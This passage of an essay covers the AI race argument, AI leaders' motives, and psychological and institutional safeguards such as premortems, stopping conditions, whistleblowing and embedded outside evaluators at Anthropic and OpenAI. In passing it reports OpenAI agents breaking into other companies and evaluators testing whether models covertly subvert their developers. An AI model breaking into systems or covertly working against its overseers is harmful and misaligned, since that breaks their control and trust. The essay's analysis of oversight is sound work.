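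The US government was using a version of the race argument against them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he added that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". By that reasoning, the danger of losing the race outweighs everything, including the danger of winning it carelessly. In the example above, this means considering the 25% and ignoring the 18%.

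### Strategy, self-interest or urgency

Alarmed leaders may keep building because the race argument is correct in their case. Amodei's conduct partly fits this explanation. He changed his mind about slowing down after new evidence, and he says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. But leaders following a sound strategy would probably have compared the risk with and without their companies, including how much those companies speed up their rivals. Neither company has published such a comparison.

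Another explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely believe something partly because it suits them. Anthropic was preparing for its stock market listing, and OpenAI hoped its own listing would value it at more than $1 trillion. In an essay discussed in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), Amodei himself called the trillions of dollars to be made from AI "the trap", because they make it so hard to impose any restraint.

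Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, believes that Amodei means what he says. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race at the time, and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". The first point is good, since an agreed slowdown hurts the leader least. Going public is weaker evidence, because a company that sincerely believed it had to stay ahead would also need the money. But it does create shareholders who would lose a great deal if Anthropic stopped.

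Self-interest could explain the calls for restraint as well as the racing. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. The New York politician Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits. The race argument is a weak excuse for that lobbying, because a rule that binds every company would not put OpenAI behind its American competitors. OpenAI might have had other objections to those bills, though.

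People can be realistic about a danger and still deceive themselves about their own part in it. According to Marks, the more senior an AI company's employees are, the more worried they tend to be. Senior employees usually have the most money at stake, so this seems to count against motivated reasoning about the danger itself. But an executive could put the risk at an alarming 20% and be biased only in thinking that it would be 25% without her company, an estimate on which her whole justification for continuing would depend.

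Urgency could also distort this judgment. A leader who feels that time is running out may exaggerate how close a rival is, or stop looking for alternatives such as an agreement. Coxon's remark about paranoia is direct testimony that something like this happens, but it comes from one person who had been at Anthropic for four months. The calls to slow down also complicate the explanation. By September the leaders' fear of AI was pushing them towards restraint, so if urgency keeps them racing, it must be mainly because they fear one another.

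*Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that leaders feel too little fear. Engineers generally try to keep a bridge's risk of serious structural failure below one in 100,000 over 50 years, whereas Amodei has cheerfully described a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe as a 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine. On this view, people in AI companies have got used to extreme risks and do not quite believe what they say. Altman's comment that he had felt a security breach "viscerally" for the first time in 2026 somewhat supports this. But the comparison with bridges is less fair than it looks, because an engineer who refuses to build a dangerous bridge can be confident that nobody will drive over it, while people who make the race argument assume that someone else will build the bridge anyway.

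These explanations can all be partly true, even of one person. Motivated reasoning seems the most likely contributing cause, because the incentives are enormous and the crucial estimates are too vague for anyone to correct. But a profitable conclusion can still be true. There is less evidence that urgency distorts judgment, and the Manhattan Project shows that people can carry on without money or fear as a motive.

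Researchers could collect better evidence on motivated reasoning without much difficulty by asking employees whether their company lowers the overall risk, then asking the same people again after they had sold their shares or left. If their answers changed without any new information about AI, that would suggest the shares had mattered. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity two months before it would have vested, which makes his criticism more credible. But we can't tell from a single resignation whether his opinion led him to leave or changed because he left.

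To test whether urgency or self-interest makes them overestimate rivals, leaders could privately record when they expect each rival to reach particular abilities, and later compare these forecasts with what happened. If they overestimated rivals mainly in the weeks after alarming news, urgency would more likely be the cause. If they overestimated rivals all the time, and especially before spending decisions, self-interest would fit better.

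A sound strategy should also include conditions for abandoning it. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not say in that passage what would convince it. Evan Hubinger had already said that the company was not clearly on track to have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If Anthropic said in advance which test results or dates would make it stop, outsiders could see whether it kept its word, and employees, unlike Feynman, would know when to reconsider.

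The most revealing evidence of a leader's motives would be whether they would sign an enforceable agreement that left their company permanently behind a rival they admitted was careful. A leader who was racing only to keep AI out of careless hands should be willing to sign. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with such a rival and assist it implies that it would. But in September 2026, Altman offered to slow down, perhaps alongside the others, which would leave OpenAI in the race.

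## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Different failures need different safeguards. One more review might keep an executive who overestimates her rivals from a reckless release, but it would make things worse for a researcher who already checks her work until three in the morning. The table matches the main safeguards to the failures they address. "Experimental" means that researchers have compared people who used the safeguard, or something close to it, with people who did not. Hardly any of the people in these studies feared a catastrophe.

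| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Judging evidence by whether it fits one's view | Experimental |
| Written forecasts, later scored | Estimates that drift with mood | Experimental for training, argued for scoring |
| Sleep | Lapses of attention and memory | Experimental |
| Exposure and response prevention | Compulsive checking | Experimental for OCD, thin for scrupulosity |
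| Peer therapy groups | Chronic strain | The provider's own figures |
| Premortems | Overconfidence in a plan | Experimental, but only for confidence |
| Real dissent | Agreeing too early | Experimental and historical |
| A fixed date for review | Alarm that nobody re-examines | Argued |
| Ethical design patterns | Letting one value override all others | Argued, with historical examples |
| Stopping conditions | Carrying on out of habit or pride | Experimental and historical |
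| Whistleblower protection | Bad news that stays inside | Historical |
| Outside evaluators | Companies judging themselves | Experimental in another industry |

### Correcting one's own estimates

Trying to be fair often does not prevent biased judgment. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Some students were told to be as objective as possible. They still preferred the study they agreed with, and their views became more extreme. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had been the opposite. Their views did not become more extreme.

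A researcher who reads an alarming test result can ask whether she would trust the method if the model had behaved perfectly. A colleague who finds the danger hard to believe should ask whether he would trust the method behind a reassuring result if the result had been alarming. The exercise should be short, because a long one can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) found that people who tried to list ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the real outcome had been predictable, apparently because the list was so hard to finish.

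Written forecasts help with a different problem, which is that people forget or reinterpret what they used to think. The usual way to score them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose a researcher gives a 30% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, such as a particular kind of security incident within a month, and only two happen. Her average score is 0.13, and it would have been 0.09 if she had said 10% each time. If 30% were right, the chance of two or fewer events happening would be only about 4%, so she has good reason to lower her estimates.

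In forecasting tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency, Philip Tetlock and his colleagues randomly chose some volunteers for training that took less than an hour. Those volunteers' forecasts were 6% to 11% more accurate than other participants'. Everyone in the tournaments had their forecasts scored, so the result does not show how much scoring itself helps. Scoring also won't settle what anyone's P(doom) should be, since the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk. But a researcher can learn from her scores whether she assigns higher probabilities to ordinary bad news in frightening weeks.

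### Rest and therapy

The evidence for sleep is better than for most of the other safeguards. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues reported an experiment on 48 healthy adults. After two weeks, the attention and working memory of those who spent no more than six hours a night in bed were about as bad as those of people who had not slept for one or two nights. They hardly noticed, and rated themselves as only slightly sleepy, which shows why a tired person's belief that she is coping is poor evidence. The experiment measured performance on simple tasks, so it can't show how much sleep improves a decision about whether to release a model.

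Rest won't cure scrupulosity, because a scrupulous person may feel guilty the whole time. The standard psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention. A patient and her therapist list the situations she fears, from easiest to hardest. She then faces them in that order without carrying out the compulsion, and learns that the anxiety fades anyway.

For a scrupulous AI researcher, the first step might be to read the news once a day, and a later one to publish a report after two reviews without asking anyone for reassurance. The aim is for her to learn to get on with her work without settling whether AI is safe or whether her report contains mistakes. The therapist shouldn't ask her to release something untested, just as treatment for a religious patient shouldn't require the patient to sin. She and the therapist could agree on the amount of checking that a calm and competent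 colleague would do.

Edna Foa and colleagues (2005) tested the treatment on 122 adults with OCD. Of those who started it, 62% had improved a lot after 12 weeks, compared with 8% of those who took a placebo pill. Some of that difference may come from the many hours the treated group spent with a therapist. Researchers have run few trials on scrupulosity separately, and apparently none on people whose feared sin is failing to prevent extinction.

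People with ordinary strain may prefer a group programme. In one run by Rethink Wellbeing, trained peers guide participants through cognitive behavioural therapy. The organisation reports that more than 150 people have taken part in three rounds, with strong improvements in well-being over 12 weeks. They came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and overlaps with AI safety. Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead has said that the programme could raise productivity by 4 to 8 hours a week.

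This figure comes from the provider itself. People usually seek help when they feel worse than normal, so many would have improved over 12 weeks without the programme. Those who like a programme are also more likely to finish it and report a gain. The organisation could test the claim cheaply by choosing at random which applicants start at once and which wait for the next round.

In December 2026 a clinician announced free online training for therapists of AI researchers, with a public directory of those who complete it. According to *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers* (Ramaiz, 2026), clients tend to spend their first few sessions explaining their jobs. Knowing the field should help with that. But a therapist who discusses the latest forecasts with a scrupulous client could easily become another person the client asks for reassurance. The first classes are due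 in January, so there are no results yet.

### Making disagreement real

Groups that share a fear can agree on a plan before anyone has looked for its flaws. The psychologist Gary Klein's remedy is the premortem. Before the group commits to the plan, the leader asks everyone to imagine that a year has passed and the plan has failed badly. Each person writes down the reasons alone, and then they compare lists. The exercise requires criticism even from people who would otherwise hesitate to offer it.

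Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. The study did not test whether the plan improved. A group already too frightened to act also does not need less confidence. An alarmed group should probably imagine more than one failure. For example, an AI company considering a pause in development could imagine first that it continued and lost control of a model, and then that it paused and a careless rival took the lead.

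Groups also appoint devil's advocates, who argue against the majority whatever their own views. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this works as well as having someone who really disagrees. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), she and her colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, and the sincere dissenter led the others to think of more and better solutions. In related work, her team found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of new arguments for their original view, perhaps because they felt they had dealt with the objections.

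Assigned dissent still seems better than none. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations on a business case than groups that sought consensus. But an AI safety organisation that wants the full benefit of dissent should invite someone who thinks its forecasts are wrong, and keep inviting her even if her objections annoy people.

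The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case in which argument changed a decision under threat of catastrophe. On October 16, 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. At first most of them, including Kennedy, favoured an air strike. They argued in secret for several days, and Kennedy stayed away from some meetings, which made it easier for people to speak freely. George Ball of the State Department objected that a surprise attack would be like Pearl Harbor, and the air force could not promise to destroy every missile. By October 20 most advisers had moved towards a naval blockade, though the military chiefs had not. Six days after Kennedy announced the blockade, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

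The advisers did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba also had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons. An air strike would probably have led to an invasion, and the invading troops might have faced those weapons. The delay therefore also protected the Americans from a danger that none of them had raised. But it added a risk too, because some of the missiles became ready to fire during that week.

One success doesn't prove that the method works. The blockade had its own dangers, and the crew of a Soviet submarine that the US Navy was forcing to the surface may have come close to firing a nuclear torpedo. But the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion is a useful comparison. Kennedy and many of the same people had approved it eighteen months earlier, with more time to decide but little open disagreement, and at least one adviser, Arthur Schlesinger, later regretted keeping quiet.

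### A date for reconsidering doom

A community whose fear lasts for decades should sometimes re-examine the fear itself, which Kennedy's advisers didn't need to do because they knew the missiles were there. In 2025 Valentine, a LessWrong writer who had belonged to the rationalist community since 2011, proposed a date for doing so. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that people should seriously reconsider the focus on doom if the situation in 2028 still feels "basically like it does today". Valentine compares this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a certain level.

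Valentine suspects that some people express an old private pain as fear for the world. If so, the danger would always seem to be getting worse, whatever happened, and forecast dates would move a few years later without anyone feeling calmer. Valentine accepts that this may not be happening and would be hard to disprove. Valentine also argues, more practically, that frightening people makes sense if their house is burning, but if it is sinking into quicksand over decades, fear will exhaust them and they will still sink.

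The first commenter to reply objected to the date, because most people they knew with short timelines expected the decisive years to be around 2032 to 2037. A quiet 2028 would hardly surprise those people. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose someone thinks the alarming view is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that it implies a 20% chance of disaster before 2028. If nothing happens, her confidence in it should fall from 50% to about 44%. Another reader predicted that in 2028 both sides would feel vindicated.

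The condition as Valentine first states it almost certainly won't be met, because the advances of 2026 have left little that resembles the middle of 2025. OpenAI's agents have broken into other companies, and the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for a slower pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team thought the rate in October was about double that of March 2024 to October 2025.

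But the post also contains a second condition, that by 2028 people see more evidence of "increasing direness" than of "actual manifest doom". That could easily be true in January 2028, but it would also be true in the last few months before a real catastrophe, so it can't help anyone decide whether the fear is justified. In a more useful review, people would agree in advance which observations would raise or lower their estimates. For instance, they could lower them if METR found that progress had returned to its earlier rate for a year, or if incidents became milder as models became more capable.

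Valentine's advice about living in terror does not depend on any of this, because someone can stop trying to frighten herself and her friends now without changing any forecast.

### Ethical design patterns

Anna Salamon's principles for emergencies concern private life, but her *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025) discusses how frightened people should act in public. It compares ethical rules to programmers' design patterns, which are standard ways of arranging code so that other people can understand and change it. People who try to calculate how each act will affect a whole society often get even the direction of the effect wrong, and Salamon thinks that efforts to reduce AI risk have backfired fairly often. Rules such as "tell the truth" make the results easier to predict. These patterns are meant for adapting to new problems, unlike fixed ethical injunctions.

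Salamon's best example is drunk driving. Before campaigners such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving changed attitudes, asking for a friend's car keys would start a quarrel. The campaigners made the request normal, and having a designated driver dealt with the objection that everyone still had to get home. Salamon calls an idea like this a bridging heuristic, because it lets people follow two rules that would otherwise conflict.

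She wants wide support for the rule that companies probably shouldn't build something if most experts think it has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. She finds that people hesitate because they also care about progress, technology that could save lives, and keeping governments from controlling research. If supporters reply that survival matters more, people who fear tyranny will fight them, and officials who want more power can use AI safety as an excuse. A compromise would have to include limits on government power, so that supporters could tell when a government had stopped acting for the reason they supported. For example, a law restricting large training runs might expire after five years unless legislators renewed it.

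The idea addresses a weakness in the argument from extreme stakes, which is that a single value can seem to cancel all the others. The objections are mainly about whether it would work. Wei Dai pointed out that societies restricted cigarettes, leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals only after these had done enormous, visible damage. He blamed the lack of undeniable evidence and the power of concentrated interests, and a better rule wouldn't remove either of them. Salamon conceded that she shouldn't have expected consensus, but thought competing values were a bigger obstacle for AI than they had been for ozone.

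Another reader pointed out that a person at a party can follow "friends don't let friends drive drunk", but a rule about what "we" should let companies do doesn't specify what an individual should do. Salamon answered that some rules help people recognise that something is wrong before anyone knows how to fix it.

Her rule's threshold is also a problem. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, so most respondents did not put it above 10%. Supporters would have to lower the threshold or explain why they count only certain experts. The history of drunk driving is encouraging evidence, but police enforcement and penalties changed in the same years as attitudes, so nobody can say how much the slogans contributed.

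### Deciding in advance when to stop

The scientists who kept building the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat had never agreed on what would make them stop. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) tested whether deciding this in advance helps. They asked students to manage a marketing budget and told them the product they had backed was doing badly. Students who had first set a minimum target, below which they would change course, put less additional money into it.

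Unlike NASA's space shuttle managers, those students had no launch date to meet. In 1985, after hot gas damaged a seal in one of the shuttle's boosters, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, but the manager responsible waived it for one flight after another. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board. A stopping condition gives little protection if a person under pressure to continue can waive it.

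Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to tell whether a condition has been met when the case is close to the limit. The company's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version put the speedup just below twofold and called it plausible that the true value was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

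The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies should honour a threshold even when they think that crossing it should not count. He says developers who are rushing to release a model will find reasons to make an exception, so they should sometimes keep a rule that now looks silly, even when doing so has real drawbacks. He would still let them relax a rule on good evidence, but he would require much stronger evidence when a release is pending. A company could make exceptions harder to get by giving the decision to someone whose bonus does not depend on the release.

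Employees are often the first to know that a company has ignored its own rules. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed more of them than auditors or the stock market regulator did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed. Protecting employees from retaliation therefore seems likely to bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden, though the study did not test any particular law.

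In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections mainly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal conduct. OpenAI had also been asking departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares for criticising the company. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. A confidential route to a board or regulator would also help frightened employees. If they can report a concern to someone with the power to check it, they have less need to decide alone whether to publish secrets, which reduces the unilateralist's curse.

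### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test models mainly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

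On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. It also says that evaluators need expertise and should not hold shares in the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

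In its first assessment after the announcement, published in November, METR could share its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason for anyone worried about a race, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions had happened, so readers at least know that they have to trust METR about evidence they cannot see.

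The assessment also shows why outside measurement is useful. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, Brinsa reports. METR estimated that the improvement of the company's models had sped up by a factor of about two, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three. The two figures measure different things, but a leader who relied on how fast work felt could badly misjudge how much time was left. In May, METR (2026) had already found that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions.

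OpenAI followed on November 16 with assessments by Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

OpenAI's terms restrict Apollo more than they first appear to. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement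 falls short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

Some critics doubt that evaluators working on these terms are independent at all. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed the social ties. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

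The best evidence on this point comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random, had them paid from a central fund and had some of their work rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies still choose their own evaluators. A government or an industry fund could assign them instead, if enough qualified people existed.

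### When to wait

Nearly all these safeguards take time, and people who expect a catastrophe soon may feel that they have none. A simple rule is to wait when

*p* × *C* > *W*

where *p* is the chance that waiting will catch an error, *C* is the cost of that error and *W* is the cost of waiting.

Short timelines can justify skipping a review. Suppose a safety team has a plan that should lower this year's risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. If the benefit builds up evenly over the year, each week of delay loses about 0.02 percentage points. Suppose a review has a 5% chance of discovering that the plan would actually raise the risk by one point, irreversibly. The review is then worth 0.05 points on average, so the team should wait one or two weeks for it, but not a month. If all the danger falls within the next three months, each week of delay loses about 0.08 points, and the team should go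 ahead without waiting even a week for the review.

The same rule limits how much checking is worthwhile. If a second review would have only a 1% chance of catching the error, its expected benefit is 0.01 points, which is less than the loss from another week's delay. A scrupulous researcher could use this calculation to stop after the first review, as long as she doesn't then recheck the calculation.

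If the team could easily reverse the plan, an error would do much less harm, and trying the plan might be the quickest way to find the mistake. Nobody can reverse a lie to the public or an attack on someone, and *C* is very large for both. People should not use the rule to reconsider whether violence is acceptable.

The rule's obvious weakness is that a frightened person supplies the numbers. She may exaggerate the harm waiting would do and be too sure of her plan to imagine an error. Records of past reviews help. If three of a company's last 40 reviews found a serious mistake, its staff should start from a *p* of about 7.5%, however confident they feel about the current plan.

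### Do safeguards make people complacent?

Someone convinced that the danger is real may object that therapy, dissent and reviews could turn people who are rightly alarmed into calm people who do too little. Salamon's essay includes an example of calm people being wrong. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis showed that doctors in Vienna could greatly reduce the death rate among women giving birth, then about 7%, by washing their hands in a chlorine solution. His hospital did not adopt the practice, and he lost his job.

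But the safeguards would have helped Semmelweis. Salamon notes that sceptical doctors could have tried handwashing for a month and counted the deaths. Under the delay rule, they had almost nothing to gain by waiting. Considering the opposite would also have challenged their view more than his, since they were rejecting strong evidence because of what it implied. These methods correct errors in either direction if people on both sides use them. An organisation that requires a premortem for every drastic step, but never for carrying on as usual, is biased towards complacency.

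People may also take more risks because they feel protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers with better safety equipment drove less carefully, which cancelled out the benefit. Most later research did not support this. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that seat belts saved lives, and found no significant evidence that drivers became more careless. But unlike a seat belt, which works whether or not the driver believes in it, an evaluator without the power to stop anything protects people only if someone acts on the findings.

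For that reason the objection is strongest against embedded evaluators. A company could point to the METR staff in its offices as proof that it is safe, while training its next model at the same speed. So far METR's published work has given readers more reason to worry, since it suggested that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold the company said it had not crossed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in real decisions. The companies could answer the objection by publishing a list of the releases and training runs they delayed or changed because of an evaluator's findings.
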